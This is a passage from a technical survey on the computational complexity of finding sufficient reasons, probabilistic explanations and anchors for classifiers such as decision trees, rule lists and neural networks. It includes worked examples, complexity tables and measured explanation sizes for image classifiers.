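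This theorem does not carry over directly to sufficient reasons, because a model that is easier than another to explain with Shapley values can be harder to explain with sufficient reasons. Computing Shapley values for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but finding its minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard. For a single unit with a smooth sigmoid output and unrestricted weights, computing exact Shapley values is intractable, whereas a greedy method finds the minimum sufficient reason of a perceptron.

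The compiled chain is still useful for checking a sufficient reason. For each fixed feature, we take the matrix for its value, and for each open feature, we sum its matrices. Multiplying these matrices along the chain counts the completions in class 1. The set of fixed features is sufficient if this count is zero or equals the total number of completions. The deletion procedure can use this check, so finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a binarized network is FPT in the width and R combined.

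### Why small rank-width does not help

The algorithms for trees and rule lists rely on a circuit theorem that needs small rank-width. A fully connected network seems to satisfy this condition easily. Two neighbouring layers of w units each, with every unit in one connected to every unit in the other, form a graph of treewidth w but rank-width 1. All units in a layer have the same neighbours, so if a decomposition keeps each layer together, the adjacency matrix across every cut has rank at most 1. The rank-width stays at 1 for any number of layers of any width.

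However, this graph leaves out the weights, so all fully connected networks with the same layer sizes have the same graph, whether they always return 1 or depend on all their features. The five-unit network above and all the other networks in that hardness proof become fully connected if we add the missing wires with weight zero. A fast algorithm for networks of rank-width 1 would therefore solve a coNP-hard problem.

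We could instead encode the weights in the graph. In a binarized layer, for example, a wire might mean weight 1 and no wire weight −1. The table for the cut between two layers then shows the signs of the weights. With 100 units on each side and random signs, the table's rank is almost always at least 97.

Even then, the theorem would not apply, because each unit compares a weighted total with a threshold and so needs a majority gate. The theorem allows only a constant number of these gates, since each adds a counting statement to the logical formula, whose length must not grow with the network. An ensemble of trees fits this limit because it takes only one vote. One can build majority gates from AND, OR and NOT gates, but the resulting circuits cannot all have bounded rank-width unless P = NP.

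Small treewidth is a stronger condition, but it is not enough either if the weights can have many digits. The subset-sum example from the section on ensembles needs only two hidden units, ReLU(s − T) and ReLU(T − s), where s is the total of the selected numbers and T is the target. The output unit adds their values, subtracts 1 and returns 0 only if s = T. The network's graph has treewidth 2 however many numbers there are, yet deciding whether the empty set is a sufficient reason is coNP-hard.

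This proof requires numbers with many digits. If a network of step units instead has small integer weights and treewidth t, an algorithm can process a tree decomposition while storing a partial sum for each of the t + 1 units in the current bag. Checking a sufficient reason is then in XP when parameterized by treewidth.

### Combining the parameters

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies parameterized complexity to explanations made of a network's units instead of its input features. Here, a circuit is some of the network's units and the connections among them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network on that input. The parameters include the depth, width, number of units, and largest weight and bias of both the network and the circuit.

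Many problems of finding small explanations for a neural network's decisions remain W[1]-hard even when quantities such as the network's depth are small. For the smallest sufficient circuit, the proof reduces from the problem of finding a clique of k nodes in a graph. The neural network has one input unit, a hidden unit for each node and each edge of the graph, and one output unit. An edge's unit is active only if the circuit contains the units for both of its endpoints, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge units are active.

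The graph with six nodes and six edges from the section on ensembles gives a network of 14 units. For k = 3, a sufficient circuit needs three active edge units. Three node units are enough if those nodes form a triangle, as R1, G1 and B2 do, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 units. In general, a sufficient circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exists exactly when the graph has a clique of k nodes. The network has two hidden layers and no weight above 1, and the circuit size depends only on k, so keeping the depth, weights and circuit size small does not make the problem FPT.

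Limiting both depth and width helps, because their product bounds the total number of units. A network with four layers of five units, counting the input layer, has 20 units and about a million possible circuits. An algorithm can test each circuit with a single run.

Adolfi and colleagues also use their proof techniques to improve existing results on explanations by input features. For sufficient reasons, the networks in this section are enough to settle the combinations of depth, width, weight range and explanation size:

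| Held constant | Free to grow | Finding a sufficient reason with at most k features |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, weights and k | Width | coNP-hard with one hidden layer, weights 1 and −1, k = 0 |
| Depth, width and k | Weights | coNP-hard with one hidden layer of two units, k = 0 |
| Width and weights | Depth and k | in P |

If the problem is hard with three quantities held constant, it is also hard with only one or two of them held constant. So holding one of the four constant is not enough for a polynomial algorithm, and the only sufficient pair is width and weight range. For that pair, the search over groups of interchangeable features runs in polynomial time, and it needs the limits only on the first hidden layer.

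These results depend on counting only hidden layers towards the width. Adolfi and colleagues define width as the size of the largest layer in the whole network. If this includes the input layer, the width also bounds the number of features, and for binary features the exhaustive search described earlier makes the problem FPT in the width alone.

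## Explanations that hold for most inputs

A few unusual combinations of values can make an exact sufficient reason much longer. The relaxed version from the section on approximation can avoid this because it only has to preserve the decision on a fraction γ of the completions. When γ = 1, it is an exact sufficient reason.

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show how much smaller the relaxed version can be. Their linear classifier has 1,000 binary features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the classifier returns 1 if the total is at least 1,250. For the all-ones input, a smallest exact sufficient reason consists of the first feature and any 250 others. If we fix only the first feature, the decision changes only when fewer than 250 of the other 999 are 1. In a random completion, about 500 of them are 1. Hoeffding's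 inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, implies that the fraction of completions that change the decision is below 10^−54.

The four-rule list from the first section classifies the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 as 0. The table shows how many completions of each set keep that decision.

| Fixed features | Completions with decision 0 | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 of 8 | 1/2 |
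| {x} | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| {y} | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| {z} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {x, y} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| {x, z} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| {y, z} | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {x, y, z} | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The smallest exact sufficient reason is {y, z}. At γ = 3/4, {z} alone is enough. Its only exception is the completion x = 0, y = 1, z = 1, which rule 4 classifies.

These fractions count all completions equally, though some may be far more likely than others. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives less weight to completions that differ from the input in more features. For example, if each open feature keeps its original value with probability 90%, the exception has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so {z} preserves the decision with probability 91% instead of 75%. Most of the complexity results below use equal weights.

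### Why deleting features one at a time fails

An exact sufficient reason is still sufficient after a feature is added to it. In the table, however, adding x to {z} lowers the fraction from 3/4 to 1/2, because decision 0 is less common among inputs with x = 0.

As a result, the deletion procedure can return a set that is not minimal. With γ = 1/2 and the order y, z, x, it removes y because {x, z} reaches 1/2, keeps z because {x} reaches only 1/4, and then removes x. It returns {z}, although the empty set also reaches 1/2.

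A second pass would remove z, but repeated passes do not always help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a classifier with three features that returns 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. For the all-ones input, fixing any one or two features preserves the decision on 1/2 of the completions, while fixing none preserves it on 5/8. At γ = 5/8, the empty set therefore qualifies. Repeated passes that start from the full set never reach it, because removing any single feature lowers the fraction to 1/2.

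The gap grows with the number of features. Suppose a classifier with ten features returns 0 if exactly one feature is 0, and 1 otherwise. For the all-ones input, leaving j features open keeps the output at 1 for a fraction 1 − j/2^j of the completions, which is 98.2% for j = 9 and 99.02% for j = 10. At γ = 0.99, the deletion procedure returns all ten features, although none are needed.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) considers such locally minimal sets, from which no single feature can be removed, as a practical substitute. Its experiments support their use, but the sets are not guaranteed to be small, as the ten-feature example shows.

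Deletion does find a subset-minimal explanation for monotone classifiers if the fractions are easy to compute and the procedure restarts after every removal. Suppose the decision is 1. Removing a feature with value 0 from the explanation never lowers the fraction. Once only features with value 1 remain, removing one never raises the fraction, so if no single feature can be removed, no group can be either.

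### Counting makes the problem harder

A single bad completion refutes an exact sufficient reason, but refuting a relaxed one requires showing that too many completions are bad. Deciding whether there are too many is a problem in the class PP, where the answer is yes exactly when more than half of a set of easily checked candidates pass.

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for circuits and any fixed γ with 1/2 ≤ γ < 1, finding a relaxed sufficient reason with at most k features is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is the class of problems that a nondeterministic polynomial-time machine can solve with an oracle for PP. By Toda's theorem, even a deterministic polynomial-time machine with such an oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

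The proof starts from the problem of deciding, for a circuit with two groups of inputs, whether some setting of the first group makes the circuit return 1 on more than half the settings of the second. An explanation can only fix features at their given values, so the proof makes two copies of each input in the first group, one with the given value 0 and one with 1. Fixing one of the copies then selects a value for that input. Whenever two copies of the same input disagree, an extra feature determines whether to flip the output, so those completions split evenly between the two outputs and do not affect the majority.

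Much of this difficulty comes from fractions extremely close to γ. If we only need to distinguish sets that reach γ from sets that fall short by at least one percentage point, sampling is enough. By the bound Wäldchen and colleagues use, about 22,000 random completions give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, and 276,000 reduce the chance of error to one in a million. These sample sizes do not depend on the number of features.

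With such a margin, trying every set of at most k features is a randomised XP algorithm for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including networks, for which the exact problem is already hard at k = 0. For 100 features and k = 2, testing all 5,051 sets takes about 38 minutes at a million classifier runs per second, with a total error probability of at most one in a million. The exponent of the running time still grows with k, and the smallest explanation size remains hard to approximate even with a margin.

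For linear models, sampling avoids the need to compute the fraction exactly, which is as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments (#P-hard). Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the ranking that solves the exact problem also gives the best set of every size here, so the algorithm only has to estimate the fractions for these nested sets. Sampling can't reliably determine whether a fraction very close to the threshold is above or below it, so the algorithm picks a random threshold within ε of the requested one. With high probability, it returns a minimum explanation for that threshold, in time polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε.

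### Decision trees

In a decision tree, the fraction is easy to compute exactly, because the number of completions that reach each leaf is either zero or a power of two. But Arenas and colleagues prove that, for every constant γ, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum relaxed sufficient reason for a tree unless P = NP. Under the same assumption, none finds a subset-minimal one when γ is part of the input, although deletion does so easily for γ = 1. It is open whether subset-minimal ones are also hard to find for a fixed γ below 1.

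The proof for subset-minimal explanations uses a formula made of two-literal clauses and a partial assignment to its variables. It is NP-hard, by a reduction from clique, to decide whether we can unassign some of the assigned variables without lowering the expected number of clauses that a random completion satisfies. The proof then builds a tree in which the fraction of completions with decision 1 equals that expected number divided by the number of clauses.

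| Model | Task | γ = 1 | γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | minimum | in P | not in polynomial time unless FP = #P |
| Decision tree | subset-minimal | in P | not in polynomial time unless P = NP |
| Decision tree | minimum | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Multilayer perceptron | check one set | coNP-complete | PP-hard |
| Multilayer perceptron | minimum | second level | NP^PP-hard |

Dynamic programming finds a minimum relaxed explanation in polynomial time when the parts of a tree share few features. Arenas and colleagues measure this sharing by the split number, the largest number of features that occur both below some node and elsewhere in the tree, and require it to be at most a constant c. For each node, explanation size and choice of which shared features to fix, the algorithm stores the best achievable fraction. For c = 3 and explanations of up to five features, that is at most 48 numbers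 per node.

The tree for the running example tests y first, then x if y = 1 and z if y = 0, so its split number is 0. If the algorithm can fix one feature and leaves y free, it can fix either z or x. Fixing z raises the fraction below y = 0 from 1/2 to 1, which makes the overall fraction 3/4. Fixing x lowers the fraction below y = 1 from 1/2 to 0, which makes the overall fraction 1/4.

### Few leaves or few conditions

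*Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, because the general circuit theorem for exact explanations of trees and rules does not cover the counting needed here.

1. Express the number of completions with the required decision as a sum over conditions. For a tree, the conditions are the paths to the leaves of the rarer class, and no two overlap. For a decision set or list, use inclusion-exclusion.
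2. Put two features in the same group if every condition either requires the same value of both or mentions neither.
3. In each group, consider fixing none of the features with a given value, one of them or all of them. Allow any number in at most one group.
4. For that group, calculate directly how many features have to be fixed to reach γ. Return the smallest explanation found.

On the four-rule list with z = 1 fixed, rule 1 covers one completion, rule 2 covers none and rule 3 covers two, with no overlap. Rules 1 and 3 assign class 0, so 3 of the 4 completions receive class 0, as in the table.

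Each of t conditions can require a feature to be 0, require it to be 1 or ignore it, so the features fall into at most 3^t groups, however many features the classifier has. Within a group, all that matters is how many features are fixed at 0 and how many at 1.

Step 3 relies on an exchange argument. Suppose a decision set returns 1 if ten features a1, …, a10 are all 1 or if ten others, b1, …, b10, are all 1, and suppose every feature of the input is 1. Fixing eight of the a-features preserves the decision on just over 25% of completions, while fixing four from each group preserves it on about 3%. In general, moving one fixed feature from group B to group A doubles the part of the count that depends only on A and halves the part that depends only on B. If both parts are non-negative, moving features in one of the two directions never lowers the count, so we can continue until one group has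 all or none of its features fixed.

This covers inputs in the rarer class of a tree and inputs that meet a condition of a decision set. For the opposite decision, each feature in a smallest explanation must rule out a leaf or condition that none of its other features rules out, so the explanation has at most t features.

In decision lists, however, both parts can be negative, a case that the published exchange argument overlooks. The following list is a counterexample:

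1. If a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 and b3 are all 1, then 1.
2. Else if a1, a2 and a3 are all 1, then 0.
3. Else if b1, b2 and b3 are all 1, then 0.
4. Else if g = 1 and h = 1, then 1.
5. Else 0.

The input has g = h = 0 and ones everywhere else, so its decision is 1. Fixing two a-features and two b-features preserves this decision on 5 of 16 completions. Fixing three from one group and one from the other preserves it on only 4 of 16, and no other set of at most four features reaches 5/16. At γ = 5/16, every minimum explanation therefore fixes only part of each group. The search in step 3 misses these explanations and returns five features. The theorem for lists may still be true, but it needs a different proof. Trying every number of fixed features in each group at least places the problem in XP when the parameter is the number of rules.

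Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider state these results:

| Model | Parameter | Relaxed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | leaves of the rarer class | FPT |
| Decision set or list | number of conditions | FPT (for lists, subject to the gap above) |
| Decision tree | explanation size | XP |

The result in the last row partly resolves a question that Arenas and colleagues had left open. They had noted that the problem is W[2]-hard in the explanation size but had no upper bound for that parameter. All three results also hold for global explanations and for a variant that allows a fixed number of exceptions instead of a fraction. In the four-rule list, for example, fixing x = 1 gives class 0 with one exception, the input 1, 0, 0.

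The algorithm also applies to exact explanations, where Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider report a large improvement over the running times from the circuit theorem. The new bound is still large because it contains the factor 4^(3^t), which is 262,144 for t = 2 and about 1.8 × 10^16 for t = 3. For exact explanations of a single tree, the direct methods described earlier, with their factor of 2^L, remain much faster. Ordyniak et al. leave open whether a single-exponential running time is possible and whether the results extend to ensembles.

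### Averaging over all inputs

*Unifying Formal Explanations* treats exact and relaxed explanations as one problem. A value function v assigns each set of features a number between 0 and 1, and the task is to find a small set S with v(S) ≥ γ. For a single decision, v(S) is the fraction in the table above. For the classifier as a whole, v(S) is the average of that fraction over all inputs. This differs from the earlier kind of global explanation, which chose feature values that force a class.

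Bassan and colleagues prove that the averaged function is monotone, meaning that fixing another feature never lowers it. The argument is short for two classes and equally likely inputs. Fixing S divides the inputs into blocks that agree on S. If a fraction p of a block receives class 0, two random inputs from it receive the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the block in half. The fractions in the two halves average to p, so their squares average to at least p², and the same holds for 1 − p.

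In the four-rule list, fixing x raises the averaged value from 1/2 to 5/8, but for the input 0, 0, 1 it lowers the fraction from 1/2 to 1/4. A set that works well on average may therefore be a poor explanation of a particular decision.

If the features are independent, the averaged function for sufficient reasons is also supermodular, so a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the list, x adds 1/8 on its own and 1/4 once y is fixed. For contrastive explanations, v measures how often redrawing the features in S changes the decision, and the averaged function is submodular, so a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. For a single decision, none of these properties holds in general, even if all inputs are equally likely.

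Monotonicity is enough for the deletion procedure to find a subset-minimal set, provided that v is easy to compute. This separates the two settings:

| Model and input distribution | Subset-minimal, one decision | Subset-minimal, average |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, independent features (sufficient) | not in polynomial time unless P = NP | in polynomial time |
| Network or tree ensemble, inputs from a fixed dataset (sufficient or contrastive) | not in polynomial time unless P = NP | in polynomial time |

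The positive result for fixed datasets holds for every model that runs in polynomial time, because the algorithm can compute the averages by going through the rows.

Even with monotonicity, a subset-minimal set may not be a minimum one. For γ = 1, a classifier has exactly one subset-minimal global sufficient reason, which contains every feature that can affect the decision. For smaller γ, Bassan and colleagues show that there can be on the order of 2^n/√n of them. Supermodularity and submodularity allow a greedy search to approximate the minimum, with the ratios given in the section on approximation.

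## Explaining a black box from a table of its decisions

People who want an explanation sometimes cannot read a classifier's rules or run it on inputs of their choice. A regulator, for example, may have only a table of past loan applications with the model's decision on each. Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider (2023), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations*, study how hard it is to explain the decision in one row of such a table. If the model refused an applicant, income and age explain the refusal when the model accepted nobody in the table with the same income and age.

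### Anchors and their coverage

An anchor for an example x is a set of features such that every example in the table that agrees with x on all of them has the same class as x. The anchor's coverage is the number of such examples, not counting x itself. The problem is to decide whether x has an anchor with at most k features and a coverage of at least c.

The paper's example has six integer-valued features, three classes and seven examples besides x. An empty cell means that the example has the same value as x:

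| | Class | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| e1 | 1 | | | | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| e2 | 1 | | | | 2 | | |
| e3 | 1 | | | | 5 | | −2 |
| e4 | 1 | | 5 | | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| e5 | 2 | −1 | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e6 | 2 | | | −1 | | −1 | 0 |
| e7 | 3 | 0 | | 0 | 0 | | 0 |

The set {f1, f3} is an anchor because e5 disagrees with x on f1, e6 on f3, and e7 on both. The other four examples have f1 = 1 and f3 = −2, so the coverage is 4.

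A smaller anchor exists. None of e5, e6 and e7 has x's value of f6, so {f6} is an anchor on its own, but only e2 shares that value and the coverage drops to 1. These are all the subset-minimal anchors:

| Anchor | Rows covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| {f1, f3} | e1, e2, e3, e4 | 4 |
| {f1, f5} | e2, e3 | 2 |
| {f3, f5} | e2, e3 | 2 |
| {f6} | e2 | 1 |
| {f3, f4} | none | 0 |
| {f4, f5} | none | 0 |

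Adding features to an anchor never raises its coverage, so a search for high coverage can ignore all other anchors.

Size alone can be misleading, because in a table of precise measurements where no two rows share a value, every single feature is an anchor with coverage zero. Dividing the measurements into ranges avoids this. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, search for rules of this kind in credit data from the company FICO. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) quotes one: the model predicted default for all 594 people with an external risk estimate of at most 63 and an average of at most 48 months on file.

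*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defines "anchor" more loosely, requiring only that it preserve the decision with high probability on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. The software tool Anchors uses this definition, with a default tolerance of 5% according to *A Sea of Words* (2022). In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) compared the tool with exact methods on 322 inputs. For 256 of them, the tool's explanation also fitted at least one row with a different decision.

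### Hitting sets without a model

Each example classified differently from x has a set of features on which it disagrees with x. In the paper's table, these sets are {f1, f4, f5, f6} for e5, {f3, f5, f6} for e6 and {f1, f3, f4, f6} for e7. The anchors are exactly the hitting sets of this family.

The sets depend only on whether each value equals x's value, so we can replace each entry with 0 if it matches x and 1 if it differs. We can also merge all classes other than x's into one. A feature with 100,000 possible values is then no harder than a binary one, whereas it would make exhaustive search over a model's inputs far slower.

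Conversely, any family of sets can be encoded as a table with one row per set, so finding an anchor with at most k features is W[2]-hard in k, even if the anchor is allowed to have zero coverage. The problem is in XP because an algorithm can try every set of k features and compare x with every row on those features. With 100 features and 10,000 rows, this takes up to 4.9 billion comparisons of feature values for k = 3 and 3.8 trillion for k = 5.

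Solvers often do much better than this bound suggests. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues used a satisfiability solver to find minimum anchors in tables of up to 10,000 rows, taken from 35 datasets. The average time was 1.4 seconds and the longest was 216 seconds. On average, these anchors fitted only about 10% of the rows with the same decision. A heuristic that also favours values shared by many of those rows found slightly longer anchors, which fitted 13%.

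### When differently classified examples are similar

The maximum difference δ is the largest number of features on which a differently classified example disagrees with x. In the paper's table it is 4. If δ and k are both small, the branching method for hitting sets of limited size finds the best anchor. It repeatedly picks an example not yet excluded, branches over the features on which that example disagrees with x, and counts the coverage of each anchor it reaches.

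With k = 2, the search might start with e6 and try f3, f5 and f6. Choosing f6 immediately gives an anchor. After f3, only e5 remains, and adding any one of its four features gives an anchor, such as {f1, f3}. After f5, only e7 remains, which gives four more anchors. The search has found nine anchors, including one duplicate and two with an unnecessary feature, and can return the one with coverage 4.

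The search has at most δ^k branches and reaches every subset-minimal anchor with at most k features. The paper bounds the running time by the product of δ^k, the size of the table, the number of examples and k, so the problem is FPT in δ and k together.

Suppose a table records which of 1,000 products each customer bought, and nobody bought more than five. Any two customers then differ on at most ten products. For k = 4, the search has at most 10,000 branches, compared with about 41 billion sets of four products.

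Ordyniak and colleagues expect δ to be small in many applications because Ordyniak and Szeider (2021) observed surprisingly small maximum differences in real data in *Parameterized Complexity of Small Decision Tree Learning*. That is plausible for sparse tables, such as the table of purchases. But in a table with many varied columns, two rows may differ in almost every column, and the bound is then little better than trying every set.

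Finding a smallest anchor is NP-hard even when δ = 2, because it is the vertex cover problem when every differently classified example disagrees with x on exactly two features.

### The graph of examples and features

Other parameters measure the structure of the table as a whole. The table's incidence graph has a node for each example and each feature, and an edge between an example and a feature if the example differs from x on that feature. An anchor is a set of feature nodes such that every example classified differently from x is adjacent to at least one of them. Its coverage is the number of examples of x's class that are adjacent to no feature in the anchor.

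Finding an anchor is FPT in the rank-width of this graph, whatever the values of k and c. If every example disagrees with x on every feature, the graph has rank-width 1, even though δ equals the number of features. The rank-width never exceeds the number of features or the number of examples, because a table's rank cannot exceed either.

The general theorem used earlier for trees and rule lists does not apply directly, because the anchor should be small while its coverage should be large. Ordyniak and colleagues therefore give a dedicated algorithm. It assembles the graph from small pieces and labels the nodes so that those with the same label in a piece have the same links to everything added later. For each piece, it records:

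- which labels contain a chosen feature;
- which labels contain a differently classified example that the chosen features do not yet exclude;
- which labels contain an example counted towards the coverage;
- how many examples it has counted, and the smallest number of features that achieves all this.

When the algorithm joins two pieces, it discards the combination if a new edge connects a chosen feature to a counted example. A new edge from a chosen feature to a differently classified example excludes that example. At the end, the algorithm takes the smallest recorded anchor that excludes every differently classified example and has coverage c.

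With w labels, each piece has at most about 2^(3w) × c records. For w = 3 and c = 100 this is 51,200, so joining two pieces may require comparing 2.6 billion pairs. The number of labels can also be exponential in the rank-width. The algorithm avoids the towers of exponentials that general theorems can produce, but it is practical only for tables with a very simple structure.

Twin-width is a more general measure, based on merging similar nodes two at a time until one is left. If only one of the two nodes being merged has an edge to some other node, the new node's edge to that node is red, and red edges stay red in later merges. The twin-width is the smallest d for which some order of merging never gives any node more than d red edges. In the paper's table, e1 disagrees with x on f4, f5 and f6, and e3 disagrees with x on f4 and f6, so merging e1 and e3 first creates one red edge, to f5.

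Graphs of bounded rank-width also have bounded twin-width, but the reverse is not true. Planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, have bounded twin-width but can have arbitrarily large rank-width.

Finding a smallest anchor is NP-hard for some constant twin-width, even with δ = 2 and c = 0. This follows from the NP-hardness of vertex cover on planar graphs. A table with one row per edge has an incidence graph that is the same planar graph with an extra node in the middle of each edge, so it is still planar and has bounded twin-width. If k is also a parameter, the problem is FPT, provided that the input includes an optimal order of merging.

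The five parameters k, c, δ, rank-width and twin-width have 32 combinations, counting the empty one:

| Combination | Number | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Any that includes rank-width | 16 | FPT |
| k with δ, twin-width or both, but no rank-width | 6 | FPT |
| k alone, or k and c | 2 | W[2]-hard, in XP |
| Any with neither k nor rank-width | 8 | para-NP-hard |

In total, 22 combinations are FPT. Adding c as a parameter never changes the classification.

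### From the table to unseen inputs

An anchor has to exclude only the rows of the table that are classified differently, while a sufficient reason has to exclude every completion with a different decision. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) contrasts the check over all inputs, which is coNP-complete, with the check on a table, which takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features, whatever the classifier.

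Explaining a neural network's decision from a table is about as hard as explaining a decision tree. The deletion procedure finds a subset-minimal anchor in polynomial time, and the greedy method finds an anchor within a logarithmic factor of the minimum size. But the table is part of the input. If it listed all 2^n binary inputs, the anchors would be the sufficient reasons, and reading the table would take as long as running the model on every input.

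An explanation drawn from a table that omits some inputs can be wrong for the model. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025) gives an example with four binary features and a table of seven of the 16 possible inputs. For the all-ones input, the first feature alone is an anchor, and a decision tree trained on the seven rows tests only that feature. But the omitted inputs include 1, 0, 1, 1, which has the same value for the first feature and receives the opposite decision. Over all 16 inputs, the all-ones input has two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, one consisting of the first and second features and the other of the second and fourth.

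Anchors for different decisions can also contradict each other. Suppose a table contains only the input (0, 0) with class 0 and the input (1, 1) with class 1. Then "the first feature is 0" is an anchor for the first row and "the second feature is 1" is an anchor for the second, but the unseen input (0, 1) fits both anchors, which imply different classes. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method can always return an explanation while keeping it subset-minimal on the table and ruling out such conflicts.

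If the table records the model's actual decisions and not just the labels it was trained on, it supports some conclusions about the model. Every sufficient reason of the model is an anchor, so the smallest sufficient reason is at least as large as the smallest anchor. Each differently classified row also yields a contrastive explanation for the model, though perhaps not a small one.

Randomly drawn rows also limit how often an anchor can fail. With 100 features, there are 166,751 sets of at most three. If more than 1% of all inputs match x on a given set but have a different class, the probability that none of them appears among m random rows is below 0.99^m. Summing this bound over all the sets shows that about 1,700 rows are enough to ensure, with probability 99%, that no anchor of at most three features is wrong on more than 1% of inputs. This is weak evidence for an anchor with low coverage,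 because an anchor that matches only 1% of inputs could be wrong on nearly all of those it matches.

An anchor for x is safe for every classifier consistent with the table if the table contains every completion of the anchor, all with the same class as x. *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other anchors are safe. Each row yields at most one safe anchor for x, so an algorithm can list them all and pick the smallest in polynomial time.

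Safe anchors are long because leaving j binary features open requires 2^j rows. With a table of 10,000 rows, a safe anchor can leave at most 13 features open, so if there are 100 features, it must include at least 87 of them. In a chess dataset with 36 binary features and 3,196 rows, Mencía and colleagues found that the smallest safe anchor had 33.68 features on average and never fewer than 31.

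## How small explanations are in measured systems

A small k makes explanations easier to find only if trained models have small explanations. Published sizes range from about five pixels of a handwritten digit to half the words of a film review. Much of this spread comes from how researchers define "sufficient", because they differ on what may replace the features outside the explanation.

### Replacement rules

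An exact sufficient reason has to preserve the decision whatever values the other features take. Most measurements on networks use a weaker rule, in which the other features stay close to their original values, take random values, or all take one fixed value, such as a black pixel or a blank token.

Even for a tiny classifier, the size of the smallest explanation can depend on the rule for setting the features outside it. The four-rule list from the first section gives the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 the decision 0, and its smallest exact sufficient reason is {y, z}. If the features outside the explanation are all set to 0, {z} is enough, because the input is unchanged. If they are all set to 1, the empty set is enough, because the input 1, 1, 1 also receives 0.

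With 1 as the replacement value, adding a feature can also make a sufficient set insufficient. The empty set is sufficient but {x} is not, because the classifier assigns 1 to the input (0, 1, 1). Sufficiency is therefore no longer monotone, and the deletion procedure's guarantee no longer holds.

With a fixed replacement value, checking a subset takes only one run of the classifier, but it also answers a different question. Suppose the input is all ones, and a blank input of all zeros receives the other decision. A subset passes the test exactly when switching on its features in the blank input changes the decision. The smallest such subset is therefore a smallest contrastive explanation of the blank input. For networks, fixing the replacement value lowers the problem's complexity from coNP-hard at k = 0 to XP.

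Every exact sufficient reason also preserves the decision under the weaker rules, provided the replacement values are legal inputs. The smallest set under a weaker rule is therefore never larger than the smallest exact one. But heuristics may miss the smallest set, so the size they report can be larger or smaller than the exact minimum.

### Image classifiers

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for small subsets that keep a model's confidence above a threshold when every other feature takes its average value. They call these sufficient input subsets and find them by backward selection:

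1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the confidence least, and repeat until no feature remains.
2. Restore the features in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.
3. Return the restored features.

Step 1 continues to the end because the confidence can drop below the threshold and then recover. This happened with an image of a handwritten 9, where stopping at the first drop would have given a larger subset. The search takes about n²/2 runs, or 307,720 for a digit with 784 pixels. It does not prove that its result is the smallest subset, because that would require a lower bound from contrastive explanations.

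Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured larger image classifiers, starting with three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The subsets that kept 99% confidence averaged less than 5% of the image, or at most 51 of 1,024 pixels. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they explained the network Inception v3. Its usual input has 89,401 pixels, so backward selection would take about four billion runs per image. They therefore ranked the pixels by gradients and masked many at a time. The subsets that reached 90% confidence averaged 9.14% of the image, or about 8,200 pixels.

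Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train networks to output an explanation along with each decision. The training penalises wrong decisions, explanations that fail to preserve the decision, and large explanations. In their main image experiments, each pixel outside the explanation may shift by at most 0.12. An explanation counts as sufficient if a ten-step automated attack finds no shift that changes the decision.

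Under this rule, explanations averaged 1.42% of the image for handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, 12.99% for CIFAR-10 and 0.46% for ImageNet. The attack still broke 0.7% of the explanations for MNIST, 9.6% for CIFAR-10 and 19.1% for ImageNet. Explanations that survived may also have counterexamples the attack missed.

A verifier can prove that no counterexample was missed. *VeriX* (2022) uses one to certify explanations against all shifts up to a given size. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, which aims to produce smaller explanations in less time.

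The size of an explanation also depends on the search method. On ImageNet, Bassan and colleagues compared their explanations with those that three other methods found for ordinary networks. Backward selection returned 0.15% of the image on average, the software tool Anchors 20.29%, and a gradient-based search 78.97%. Larger explanations survived the attack more often, with 91% surviving for the gradient-based search and 77% for backward selection.

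### Text classifiers

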